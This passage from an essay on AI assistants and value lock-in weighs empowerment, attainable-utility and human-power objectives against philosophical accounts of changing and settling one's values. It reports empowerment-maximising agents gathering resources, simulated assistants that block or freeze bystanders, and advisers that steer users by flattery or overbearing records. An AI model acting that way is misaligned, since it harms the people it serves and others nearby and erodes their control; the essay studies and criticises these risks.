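Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions. Most participants (78 per cent) said they would rather use Empower (p = 0.015). They accepted few suggestions from either assistant, but accepted Empower's 31 per cent more often (8.08 per cent against 6.18 per cent) and deleted less of what they had accepted from it. A smaller majority (61 per cent) found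 Empower's suggestions more relevant, but with so few participants that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

It is unclear how much of this came from stopping in the right places. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the comparison assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long, so participants may have liked being interrupted less. The study's threshold was also loose, at one in sixteen, so a training example could run through three 50/50 choices in a row before it stopped.

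The larger difficulty for avoiding lock-in is that Empower treats predictable text as unimportant. This is reasonable for the routine parts of a program, but the lawyer's reply to an offer of more work is also easy to predict after eighteen months of working towards partnership. An email assistant built on the same principle would write "yes, happy to take this on" for her and leave her to choose only the sign-off. If she is locked in, she is likely to be most predictable on the questions she most needs to reconsider. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could take predictable actions automatically, which would make this worse because the lawyer would not see the reply before it was sent.

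### Preserving the ability to pursue many goals

Attainable utility preservation is a related measure, but it applies to the assistant's own abilities. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their system has a main task and a set of auxiliary goals. Before acting, it compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after the action with how well it could do so after doing nothing:

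penalty = average of |ability after acting − ability after doing nothing|

A system that smashes a vase can no longer pursue any goal that requires the vase, so it receives a penalty. The auxiliary goals used to calculate the penalty do not have to be good guesses about what people want. In small simulated worlds, even randomly generated goals made the system more careful, presumably because destroying something tends to affect many goals at once.

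The penalty also applies to gains, which discourages a system from accumulating power. This is useful because systems that maximise their own empowerment do accumulate power. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists gathering resources among the expected results, and one of the paper's agents built a house in the survival game Crafter. But the measure can miss a loss to the person. If the lawyer's assistant takes over all her dealings with clients, she may slowly lose her skill at handling them, while the assistant's own abilities barely change.

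Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure the person's abilities instead. They take a wide range of goals she might have and estimate the chance that she would attain each one if she pursued it. In the form that Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, analyse, her power is:

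power = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of (chance of attaining the goal)<sup>ζ</sup>

Heitzig and Potham require the exponent ζ to be greater than 1, so that one goal a person can certainly attain counts for more than two goals with a 50 per cent chance each. With ζ = 2, a person who can certainly attain any of eight goals has 3 bits of power. If the chance of attaining each goal is only 50 per cent, she has log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit, the same as someone with two certain goals. Unlike empowerment, this measure excludes control over things that do not affect any goal.

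### Which options to keep

That difference matters because empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally. An assistant that offered the lawyer 1,024 colour schemes for her calendar would give her 10 bits of empowerment, while one that kept eight careers open would give her 3. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. An assistant that maximises empowerment may prefer to give a person broad control over things irrelevant to all her possible goals, even when it could have let her attain every one of them. In their simulations of random environments, empowerment was correlated with measures that take goals into account, but the same situation scored highest on both only about half the time.

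There are proofs that empowerment helps people get what they want, but they assume that a person's possible wants are spread evenly over all states, which is unlikely. Under this assumption, Myers and colleagues show that empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward if the person can reach every state and the assistant looks far enough ahead. Ji, Levine and colleagues prove a similar result, but they also show that without the assumption, a person can have any amount of empowerment and gain almost nothing from it if what she cares about lies outside what she controls.

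A list of goals solves this problem, but somebody has to write the list. Suppose it contains twelve legal careers and one entry for teaching, and the lawyer would succeed at any of them if she tried. Losing teaching lowers her power from log₂ 13 to log₂ 12, or by about 0.1 bits. If the list instead has the same twelve legal careers and twelve kinds of teaching, losing all the teaching entries lowers her power by a full bit. Her life is the same in both cases, and only the designer's division of teaching into entries differs. The designer has to judge which differences between careers matter enough to deserve separate entries, and the assistant was meant to avoid that judgement.

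A defender could reply that a broad list commits the designer to much less than a single guess does, and this seems right. If a lawyer turned out to want to teach, an assistant with a rough list that included teaching would serve the lawyer better than one that had settled on partnership. Heitzig and Potham think that gently maximising a suitable measure of human power might be safer than maximising an estimate of what people want.

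But choosing one option can rule out others, and then the assistant has to weigh them. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. Almost any large undertaking appears to reduce a person's options when they are measured over only a few years.

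Staying undecided also has drawbacks. In Ji, Levine and colleagues' hillside example, the empowerment-seeking agent climbs to the top, where all the trails begin, and an agent that seeks only potential empowerment has no reason to come down again. An assistant with this objective might keep the lawyer from committing to a career path for as long as it could. The option-value calculation gives her a reason to stop waiting once she knows what she wants, because another year would lower her payoff by 1 and teach her nothing. Empowerment provides no such reason, because it measures what she could do and not whether she has anything left to learn. It also omits any value in committing to something, which a person may prize for its own sake.

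### What other people lose

An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow those of others nearby. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed this in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* for assistants that maximise one person's empowerment. They had in mind caregiving, where a patient's assistant may share a home with family members.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often this happens in simulation. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant in a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring their goal. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment beside this assistant with their empowerment beside one that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts, out of 100 in each row, in which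 the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant never aimed to harm the bystander. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant did not move the box because doing so would not have helped the user.

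Only the differences between the two kinds of assistant in the first two rows could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant that infers goals treats the bystander's movements as interference and learns to freeze the bystander. The empowerment-maximising assistant expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to do this. On this evidence, harm to third parties is an objection to personal assistants in general, and a somewhat weaker one to this view than to serving a user's inferred goals. But the evidence comes from five-by-five grids with simulated people who never adapt to being blocked.

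An assistant could also take the bystander's empowerment into account. When Yang and colleagues trained one to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, it increased the bystander's in 52 per cent of the layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct way to weight the two people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an inequality-averse objective, in which power counts for more when it goes to people who have little. Under such an objective, the lawyer's assistant might not book every good case for her before her colleagues have seen the list.

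### Powerful people with fixed minds

Someone can have a great deal of power over the world without being able to reconsider how to use it. Suppose the lawyer has savings, a standing offer from a school and no dependants. She could leave tomorrow, so she scores high on any of these measures, but she is still locked in if she can no longer take seriously any reason to leave. Conversely, a prisoner with almost no empowerment may be rethinking everything he believes.

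Effective empowerment looks more promising because it depends on what a person actually does, but it measures only how varied her behaviour is, not her reasons for it. It would be low for someone who always takes the same path, whether or not she had considered every path and was choosing the best one, and highest for someone who chose at random.

The measure could perhaps be extended from the states of the world a person can reach to the values and beliefs she can reach. This is only a proposal. Myers and colleagues apply empowerment to positions in a game, Ellis and colleagues apply it to program text, and the goals in Heitzig and Potham's framework concern states of the world.

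A direct extension would measure how much the lawyer's own actions, such as what she reads and whom she sees, can affect what she later values. That measure would count too much. If she could visit a hypnotist who would implant any of eight ambitions on request, she would gain 3 bits without becoming any better able to think about her aims.

A better version would use reasons instead of actions, and measure how much information the reasons she encounters give about the views she ends up with. Suppose she is equally likely to hear a sound case for leaving the law or for staying. If nine times in ten her later view matches the case she heard, the measure is about 0.53 bits. If she wants to stay regardless of which case she hears, it is zero. To avoid rewarding gullibility, the measure would have to subtract her response to influences other than reasons, such as flattery or the order in which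 the assistant lists her choices. Someone completely swayed by both reasons and these other influences would score 1 − 1 = 0, the same as someone who always wants to stay.

Even so, a designer would have to say which arguments are sound, and nobody can observe how the lawyer would have responded to an argument she never heard. Maximising the measure could also be harmful, because an assistant could raise the lawyer's score by unsettling convictions she has good grounds for. A person whose career plans depend on the last sound argument she heard scores higher than one who has already weighed the arguments on both sides. It would be safer to use the measure as a warning, by checking whether a person's score had fallen after months with an assistant, than to make it the assistant's goal.

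## The view that an assistant should protect how people change their minds

On this view, an assistant should protect how people change their minds and leave the result to them. It may be impossible to say whether the lawyer should become a partner or a teacher, but it is easier to judge how she decides. She might spend a month helping at a school, talk to friends who have left the law, and decide that she prefers teaching. Or her assistant might steer her to the same choice by flattering her whenever she mentions teaching and changing the subject whenever she mentions law. Most people would object to this steering even if they thought teaching was right for her.

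This view permits more influence than an inaction baseline does. An assistant could give the lawyer an argument that overturns her career plans, provided she can assess and reject it. The view also requires more than keeping options open, since someone with many careers available may have lost the ability to think about them.

### Three premises about changing values

The researcher Nora Ammann argues for this view in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Her premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

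Ammann considers a change in values genuine only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist or come to support a strong state that keeps the peace by force, and the early dislike does not determine which. Her main argument is that people, because their minds are limited, keep meeting situations they have never considered. They cannot already have a view about something they had no way to imagine, so forming one changes their values.

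A sceptic could say that people's values stay fixed and only their means of pursuing them change. Someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it holds chocolates will lose interest when she finds it empty, though she likes chocolate as much as ever. Perhaps the lawyer, too, always wanted respect and learns that teaching would bring it. Ammann replies that we can always invent a deeper, fixed value to explain a change, so the explanation fits every case and is uninformative. This does not prove that people have no fixed values, but the case for protecting how people change their minds hardly depends on that claim. An assistant that kept the lawyer from discovering that teaching would bring her respect would harm her whether or not her values are fixed.

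To support the second premise, Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley watches jazz videos that a recommender system offers and becomes obsessed within weeks.

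All three end up with the same taste, so any difference between them must be in how they acquired it. Ammann judges each case by how far the person determines the process, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have quit at any point, but the cult undermined Elsa's ability to quit. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, and the platform had a commercial interest in the outcome. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of political institutions. People can accept a government as legitimate while disliking its policies.

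Some good changes are dangerous to stop halfway. For example, a person might want a treatment for addiction that she cannot interrupt once it begins. Ammann accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out changes people would have welcomed, such as pressing a button that makes everyone peaceful with no way to back out. She thinks giving up the criterion would risk much worse outcomes, and she doubts that each person has a single idealised future self whose approval could determine which changes are acceptable.

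The third premise is the least controversial. Values change through new information, new experiences and reflection. The lawyer's assistant affects all three when it chooses what she reads, plans her week and talks her through a bad day. The size of these effects is a separate, empirical question.

### Mill's reason for keeping values open to revision

Ammann argues that preventing someone from changing her mind can wrong her, though it may seem less serious than brainwashing because she stays as she was. Ammann's most useful argument comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. People have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they probably hold some mistaken values now. They should act on their best current understanding, but also protect their ability to find out that it is wrong. Mill made this argument for free speech, and later commentators extended it to people's plans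 for their lives.

Unlike the option-value calculation, Mill's argument does not require a probability that the lawyer will want to teach. Suppose she held five firm convictions at twenty and has since given up two, or 40 per cent. If she has the same chance of giving up each of her five current convictions, independently of the others, the chance that she will keep all five is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 per cent. She therefore has good reason to expect that she will give up at least one, even if she doesn't know which.

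A person who has given up a conviction she held at twenty may have been right to hold it. If so, she is wrong now and still needs to be able to revise her views.

Ammann adds, adapting an argument from John Rawls, that people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their place in it would want everyone to be free to revise their values. These arguments imply that nobody should take away this freedom, not that people should use it often.

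### How a profile can narrow what a person values

An assistant could block change without trying to. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes what he calls value collapse, in which simplified, explicit measures replace richer values. People notice what they value, and when they express a value as a measure, such as a student's average grade, they draw a sharper line between what deserves attention and what does not. Grades leave out wisdom and curiosity, so students and teachers who focus on grades notice those qualities less. They then have fewer chances to discover that the measure omits something they care about, and the measure comes to dominate their decisions.

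An assistant's profile of a user could have this effect. Suppose the lawyer's profile lists partnership as her goal and tracks hours billed, clients won and evenings spent with senior partners. She sees the totals every Sunday and starts to judge her weeks by them. One Thursday she spends two hours helping a trainee understand a contract, and enjoys it more than anything else that week. That Sunday's totals show only that she billed two hours less. The assistant then plans the next week to avoid such interruptions.

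Every entry in the profile may have been accurate when she agreed to it. The harm comes from what the profile omits, once she and the assistant both use it to decide what matters. Inferring her aims more accurately would not fully solve this, because any profile short enough to use will omit something.

Ammann expects AI to strengthen the effect. A person reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm wants something its criteria omit. A system that applies the criteria more consistently gives the firm fewer such surprises. One assistant can also apply the same profile to someone's work, hobbies and friendships.

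Explicit measures also have benefits. The historian Theodore Porter observed that numbers are easy to use across contexts because they leave out local detail, and a lawyer who counts her dinners with friends may notice that she has stopped having them. Ammann does not claim that measures always narrow attention, and she allows that people could pair them with other ways of noticing mistakes. Her examples, such as grades, citation counts and step counts, make value collapse plausible, but they do not show how often it happens or that the profiles kept by AI assistants cause it.

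### Following each new self or holding to the old one

Even an assistant with a flexible profile of its user has to decide when to change it. Lang describes the Anchoring Problem, which is whether to follow the user's latest self or hold to her original values. This problem becomes pressing when the user says that the assistant's profile of her is wrong.

Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value but disown it because living up to it is hard, like a lapsed vegetarian who says she never cared much about animals. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will.

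If a person says "I have never wanted that," it suggests that the assistant's model of her was faulty, while "I no longer want that" suggests that she has changed. But someone making excuses may say either. Lang discusses a man who accepts utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most good. When his adviser shows him how much the theory would demand of him, he rejects it as too demanding. He may have learned something about what he really believes, or he may be making an excuse because the theory would be hard for him to follow.

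An assistant that always follows the user's latest wishes will indulge lapses and whims, while one that always holds to her old values will miss real changes. When the concern is lock-in, the second error is usually worse. If the assistant wrongly accepts that the lawyer no longer wants partnership, she can correct it the following week, as long as it has not already turned down work for her. If it wrongly rejects her change of mind, it will keep planning her weeks around partnership and make the change harder to complete.

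### Values a person cannot yet describe

Asking the lawyer to explain herself may not solve the problem, because she may be growing into a value she does not yet understand. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. Daniel could not have said what was good about jazz before he learned to hear it. If he could have, he would already have had much of the appreciation he was trying to acquire. He acted on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of something whose value the person hopes to understand later. In a passage that Lang quotes, Callard writes that such a reason has a "proximate face that speaks to the person she is now". The person can fully understand the rest of the reason only after she has changed.

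Suppose the lawyer offers to run her firm's training sessions and tells her assistant that they will help her become a partner. She is sincere, and this is the only reason she can give, but she is also starting to discover that she loves teaching. The assistant records the sessions as a step towards partnership. Six months later, it finds that they have not improved her chances and suggests dropping them. By faithfully following her stated reason, it has cut off the value she was beginning to acquire.

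Callard's account also explains why careful thought may not settle such a conflict. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but can value both at once. Some other values can't be held at the same time. When the vegetarian thinks as a vegetarian, the taste of meat is no reason at all to eat it, but when she gives in to temptation, she eats it for the taste. She has no single outlook from which to weigh the taste against her vegetarian values.

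Lang recommends that an adviser normally support the outlook a person endorses on reflection, while recognising that a conflicting outlook may be a new aspiration. He illustrates the danger of always supporting the endorsed outlook with Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes this is wrong and feels guilty about it. An adviser that supported Huck's considered judgement would have told him to turn Jim in.

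### Reasoning with the assistant

*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma that any personal adviser faces. Without help, people may be overwhelmed by complex decisions, but with it, they may let someone else control how their choices are presented. Lang proposes what he calls co-reasoning, a continuing dialogue in which the adviser neither simply obeys the user nor decides for her. The adviser confronts her with gaps between the values she states, the person she aspires to be and what she does. It can compare her behaviour over long periods, while she knows how her life feels and what has happened outside their conversations. Each can ask the other for reasons.

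The adviser might first ask the man who has rejected utilitarianism whether he ever accepted it, and how he felt when the theory suggested giving away his spare money. It could then ask why the theory now seems wrong to him, and whether he has faced demands before that seemed excessive. It would then decide whether to revise its models of him, expecting more explanation for a sudden, large and poorly motivated change than for a small one. He would only have to show that his values had changed, not defend the new ones. The adviser could not veto his decision, but it could decline to update its models of him.

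This procedure works better for someone making excuses than for an aspirant. Lang believes that co-reasoning suits aspirants because it supports them without doing their work for them. But an aspirant's change may be large and hard to explain, so she faces a high burden of proof that she may struggle to meet. Lang accepts that people sometimes cannot say why they feel differently, and recommends that the adviser wait before updating in such cases. But while the lawyer's assistant waits, partnership stays in her profile and continues to shape her weeks. Waiting would be neutral only if the assistant also stopped acting on the disputed aim.

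### Who wins the argument

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) argues that values do not form a tidy system, which limits both personalised and general-purpose moral advisers. An adviser therefore cannot simply extend a person's past judgements to a new case. Lang also quotes Queloz's objection that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Co-reasoning partly answers this objection, because the user still makes the decision.

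In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz argues that the AI and the user have unequal power in co-reasoning. He imagines an adviser telling a user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, that her behaviour shows a stable pattern and that her present view is an outlier. The adviser could be wrong, but its perfect recall would make it hard to resist. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes a similar pressure from a system that corrects for a person's biases, saying that "overriding it starts to feel like pride" once the system is right often enough.

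Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that strong evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives told the user the same thing, or she found the same pattern in her own diary, she ought to take it seriously.

Lang is right about evidence of what she used to value. But she and the adviser disagree about whether she has just changed, and the record says much less about that. Suppose the lawyer affirmed her wish for partnership on all 132 occasions and now says that she no longer wants it. The record suggests that she seldom changes her mind, but it also suggests that she seldom disowns this aim on a whim. A standard rule for events that have not yet happened puts the chance of each at 1 in 134. If she would announce a real change nine times in ten, the probability that she has really changed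 is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 133/134) ≈ 0.48

So the 132 occasions leave the question almost evenly balanced. The answer depends on how often she has taken such remarks back. If she had disowned the aim on 20 of those occasions and returned to it each time, the same calculation would give about 4 per cent, and the assistant would have good reason for doubt.

The comparison with friends also overstates the strength of the assistant's evidence. Thirty friends have seen her in different settings and can make different mistakes. The 132 entries were all collected by one assistant, and many may be her replies to its suggestions, so they should not be counted as independent.

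Queloz also worries that a company or state that controls the adviser could use it to manipulate people. Lang answers that a properly personalised adviser would take information only from its user, but he treats making companies comply as a separate problem. Queloz proposes that preventing domination take priority, that the public be able to contest the norms advisers use, and that advisers recognise some burdens as civic rather than personal. For instance, if the lawyer is exhausted because her firm overworks everyone, an adviser should not treat this as a failure of her resolve. Lang agrees that preventing domination should take priority. He also supports letting the public contest advisers' norms, with reservations about how far democratic control should extend. He rejects designing advisers to treat some burdens as civic, because an adviser that pushed political beliefs on its user would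 no longer be personalised.

### Judging the process without judging the result

A process view is supposed to work even when people disagree about which values are good. One way to test this is to swap the values and keep the process the same. Anyone who condemns Elsa's cult should also condemn a cult that uses the same drugs and pressure to make people generous. Someone who would excuse the second cult is judging the result. Ammann's criterion passes this test because both cults are illegitimate under it.

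Ammann's criterion favours self-determination. A woman who enters a monastery may freely promise obedience and want her superiors to shape her values. Under the criterion, her later development looks suspect because she cannot easily redirect it, even though she meant to give up that control. Parents also instil values before a child can consent, and Kanwal and Tran note that democratic institutions deliberately cultivate values such as fairness and tolerance. Ammann calls her account provisional and plans to test it on parenting and education.

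Standards of good reasoning carry assumptions too. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) discuss a proposed "Socratic" assistant that would question people about their values and assess the rigour of their answers. They argue that emphasising logical argument may favour particular theories of what moral judgements are and leave less room for emotion. Huck would have done badly in such a conversation, because his sympathy for Jim was sounder than any argument he could have given.

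Kanwal and Tran propose that a person's values should develop in a way that is coherent, reflectively endorsed, well grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation, and empowering. Huck's decision fails at least the test of reflective endorsement, which suggests that even a plausible list can exclude a change most readers would welcome. Kanwal and Tran also cite feminist and critical race scholarship on preferences formed under inequality. For example, a woman may lower her ambitions year by year because her firm passes over mothers. Nobody has manipulated her, but we can't say whether she determined the change herself without a view about which options she should have had.

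Lang concedes that an adviser cannot be neutral about how values change. Letting each user choose a theory of value change would not help, because the user might later revise that theory. The adviser would then have to use the old theory to decide whether to accept the new one, and accepting the new one would undermine the basis for that decision. He suggests that developers may need to tell users which theory an adviser relies on.

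The view can therefore be neutral about whether the lawyer should pursue partnership or teaching, but not about whether people should direct their own lives or submit to someone else's direction. This limited neutrality is probably enough for much of what a personal assistant does, because people who disagree about the lawyer's career can still agree that flattery is a bad way for her to choose it.

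### Telling a legitimate change from an induced one

The lawyer's own explanation is unreliable. If she is aspiring to something, she may have little to say about why. A ready explanation wouldn't settle the matter either, since people in the jam experiment readily justified choices they had never made. Her feelings are also ambiguous. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself points to weakness of will, and that feeling estranged from an old aim points to a real change. But Huck felt guilty, and Elsa may well feel estranged from her life before the cult.

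We learn more from what she could do while the change was under way. The change is more likely to be her own if the assistant stopped suggesting schools when she asked, and if she ignored some of its advice or talked to people who disagreed without the assistant making this harder. If she never tried to stop, we learn less, because she may not have wanted to.

A break from the assistant would provide further evidence. If her interest in teaching disappears after a month without its suggestions, the suggestions were probably sustaining it. If the interest survives, it may still be illegitimate, since Elsa could love jazz for years after leaving the cult. We could then tell the person how the change came about and see whether she still stands by it. Finley might learn that the platform recommended jazz to keep people watching, listen again and still find the music good. This check requires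 an honest record of what the system did, and it may fail if the influence has also damaged the person's judgement.

Researchers can look for induced change in a group by varying something that gives nobody a reason to change their mind. Suppose an assistant discusses careers with 1,000 undecided lawyers, mentioning teaching first to a random half and law first to the others. A year later, 58 per cent of the first group prefer teaching, compared with 42 per cent of the second. Allowing for chance, at least 16 per cent of these lawyers would have ended up with a different preference if the order had been reversed. The same gap would not be suspicious if the groups had instead differed in whether they received accurate figures on teachers' pay, because pay is a reason to choose one career over another. The experiment cannot identify which lawyers the order swayed, so each lawyer would learn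 only that the order might have produced her preference.

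## The view that people are entitled to settle

Suppose the lawyer thinks about her career for a year, leaves the law to teach, and tells her assistant that she does not want to discuss it again. An assistant designed to keep her open to change might still send her a partnership vacancy every month and ask whether she has any regrets. If a friend did this, she could fairly complain that he did not take her decision seriously. On the view that people are entitled to settle, she may stop reconsidering some questions, and her assistant should help her do so.

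Much of what people value depends on treating some questions as settled. A couple who reconsidered their marriage vows every week would get little security from them, and a religious novice who had to defend her faith every morning would have little time to practise it. For someone recovering from addiction, reopening the question is itself dangerous. Suppose a man who has stopped drinking has an independent 99 per cent chance of refusing each time his AI assistant suggests a drink. His chance of refusing all year is about 89 per cent if the assistant suggests a drink monthly, but about 3 per cent if it does so daily.

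A person who has settled a question is not locked in as long as she could still reopen it for a good reason. Mill's argument for keeping values open to revision requires that she be able to do this, but doesn't require anyone to keep prompting her.

### Why Ulysses wanted the ropes

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026) discusses how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

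The philosopher Jon Elster explains in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) that people restrict their own freedom to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, where a plan that looked best in advance stops looking best when the time comes. They can remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. For example, an assistant could refuse to order a takeaway, charge a penalty for it, hold the order overnight, or hide the restaurant's adverts. For someone who, like Ulysses, has reason to be bound, a longer menu can be worse than a shorter one it contains, contrary to the assumption behind the case for option value.

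According to Bruno Verbeek, Elster defines what a person prefers as what she would choose if offered the choice. On this definition, if Ulysses hears the song and prefers to go to the Sirens, he cannot stay on course by resolve alone, so he needs the ropes. This explains why he binds himself, but it gives the crew no reason to obey his earlier order if he later manages to countermand it.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, asks how a helper should choose between the two. He recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab clearly begs them to stop, knowing what an untreated wound would do. The sailors ignore him, and he bears them no grudge afterwards. A lucid plea to stop therefore does not always free helpers from their duty to continue.

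But Schelling thinks later preferences should normally govern. If he expects to want a film tonight, he makes sure his hotel room has a television. He would pay extra for a room with the television disconnected only if he now disapproved of that later wish. He also admits that some cases are hard, such as a daughter who wants help starving herself to be thin, or a smoker so sure to relapse that it might be better to stop trying to quit. And he warns that he is not impartial about people who refuse to get out of bed, because he writes only when he is awake. An assistant's stored instructions have a similar bias, because they reflect only the moods in which the person writes them.

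### Why plans resist reconsideration

Most people keep most of their plans without binding themselves to them. Michael Bratman (1992) argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that this is often reasonable, even when a fresh look would lead to a different choice. Deliberation takes time, and people have to coordinate each plan with other people and with their own other plans. Once the lawyer decides to teach, she gives notice, enrols on a course and moves closer to the college. Reopening the decision would put all of these arrangements in doubt.

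In one of Bratman's examples, someone chooses a play over a piano concert and finds at the theatre that the tickets cost more than expected. Suppose reconsidering would lead him to choose the concert, which would be better by 3 points, but he would lose 5 points in time and disruption. He is better off seeing the play. Nobody can do this calculation for every surprise, so people rely on habits, and Bratman counts a habit as reasonable if it serves a person's desires well enough over the long run. If one surprise in twenty justifies a change worth 30 points and each reconsideration uses up 2, someone who reconsiders every time loses 40 points to gain 30. An AI assistant that raised every surprise with its user would give them this habit of reconsidering too often.

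Stability also makes some projects possible. Bratman mentions writing a book, where the author can justify the early sacrifices partly because she knows she won't reopen the decision at the first excuse. Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes how he later tied the rules of planning to self-governance, which requires a coherent standpoint that can "speak for" the person. This helps explain why constant prompting seems disrespectful as well as annoying, since it treats a plan the person has made her own as just another passing wish.

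Bratman calls plans "not irrevocable" and thinks a person should reconsider one when it is obvious to her that changing course would be worth the trouble, unless she has special reason to distrust her judgement. He discusses a puzzle in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a mild toxin the next afternoon. The billionaire pays before the time to drink. Edward McClennen argued that one should form the intention and then drink, because people do better with a policy of sticking to such plans. Bratman replies that by the afternoon a reflective person has no reason to drink.

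Bratman conjectures, though, that designers might reasonably build the stricter policy into a planning machine, because they care about its long-run results and the machine does not have to justify each act to itself. That would not entitle an assistant to apply the policy to its user, because it would be enforcing her plans, and she is the sort of reflective person for whom he rejects the policy.

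### Preferences that adapt to what is possible

Some preferences settle because the alternatives are out of reach. The fox in the fable cannot get the grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms or changes it in response to the options she has, and many regard such preferences as irrational. An assistant looking for lock-in might be equally suspicious when a failed pianist no longer cares much about playing.

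Yet everyone's tastes in food and work depend partly on what was available, and it would be odd to call them all irrational. Defenders of adaptive preferences suggest judging a preference by the person's own appraisal of it. If the former pianist examines her preference for a quieter life and stands by it, she is entitled to pursue it. An assistant that kept sending her audition notices would only make her unhappy.

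It also matters whether the fox is mistaken about the grapes or has lost interest in them. If he falsely believes they are sour, someone can correct him, but if he knows they are sweet and no longer wants them, there is no mistake to correct. An assistant could likewise tell the lawyer that she has underestimated teachers' pay without asking her to reconsider her career.

The circumstances that shaped a preference may also shape the person's appraisal of it, which weakens this test. The woman who lowered her ambitions because her firm passes over mothers may sincerely approve of her lowered ambitions. Requiring her to know everything relevant would be too demanding, but accepting any approval would be too lenient, because people can also approve of inconsistent preferences. A standard of adequate reflection lies somewhere between these, but nobody has specified it precisely enough for an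 assistant to apply.

### Alice and the young Russian

Carroll and colleagues leave open what the assistant should do when Alice, who told it to refuse unhealthy food, asks for some. Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a more drastic commitment. A nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as no longer the same person. In middle age, now cynical, he asks her to revoke the document.

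Parfit compares this to the case of someone who asks a friend never to give her cigarettes. She cannot release the friend by begging, because addiction clouds her judgement. The Russian, however, is of sound mind, and most people believe that such a person can always release others from promises made to him. So if his wife is still bound, there must be another reason.

Parfit holds that a person's identity over time consists largely of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, we may speak of a later self. The wife could then regard her promise as made to the young man, so that his later self cannot release her from it, just as nobody can release her from a promise to a dead friend to help his children. Parfit claims only that his view of identity makes this understanding of the promise more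 plausible.

The table applies each account to both cases. Elster explains why people bind themselves but not whose decision should stand, so the first row extends his account to that question.

| Account | Who has authority over Alice's dinner | Who has authority over the Russian's land |
|---|---|---|
| Elster on self-binding | Earlier Alice, if she was guarding against cravings like tonight's | The young man, who foresaw that his ideals would fade |
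| Bratman on stable plans | Earlier Alice, unless new facts clearly justify a change or she has dropped the goal | The older man, whose desires have changed and who has no special reason to distrust himself |
| Defence of adaptive preferences | Whichever Alice holds the preference she stands by on reflection | The older man, if he stands by his new outlook on reflection |
| Parfit on later selves | Present Alice, if no craving clouds her judgement, since a change of diet hardly makes a new self | The young man, to whom the wife made her promise |

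Bratman's verdict on the Russian also partly extends his view beyond his main examples, which assume that a person's basic desires stay the same while her beliefs change.

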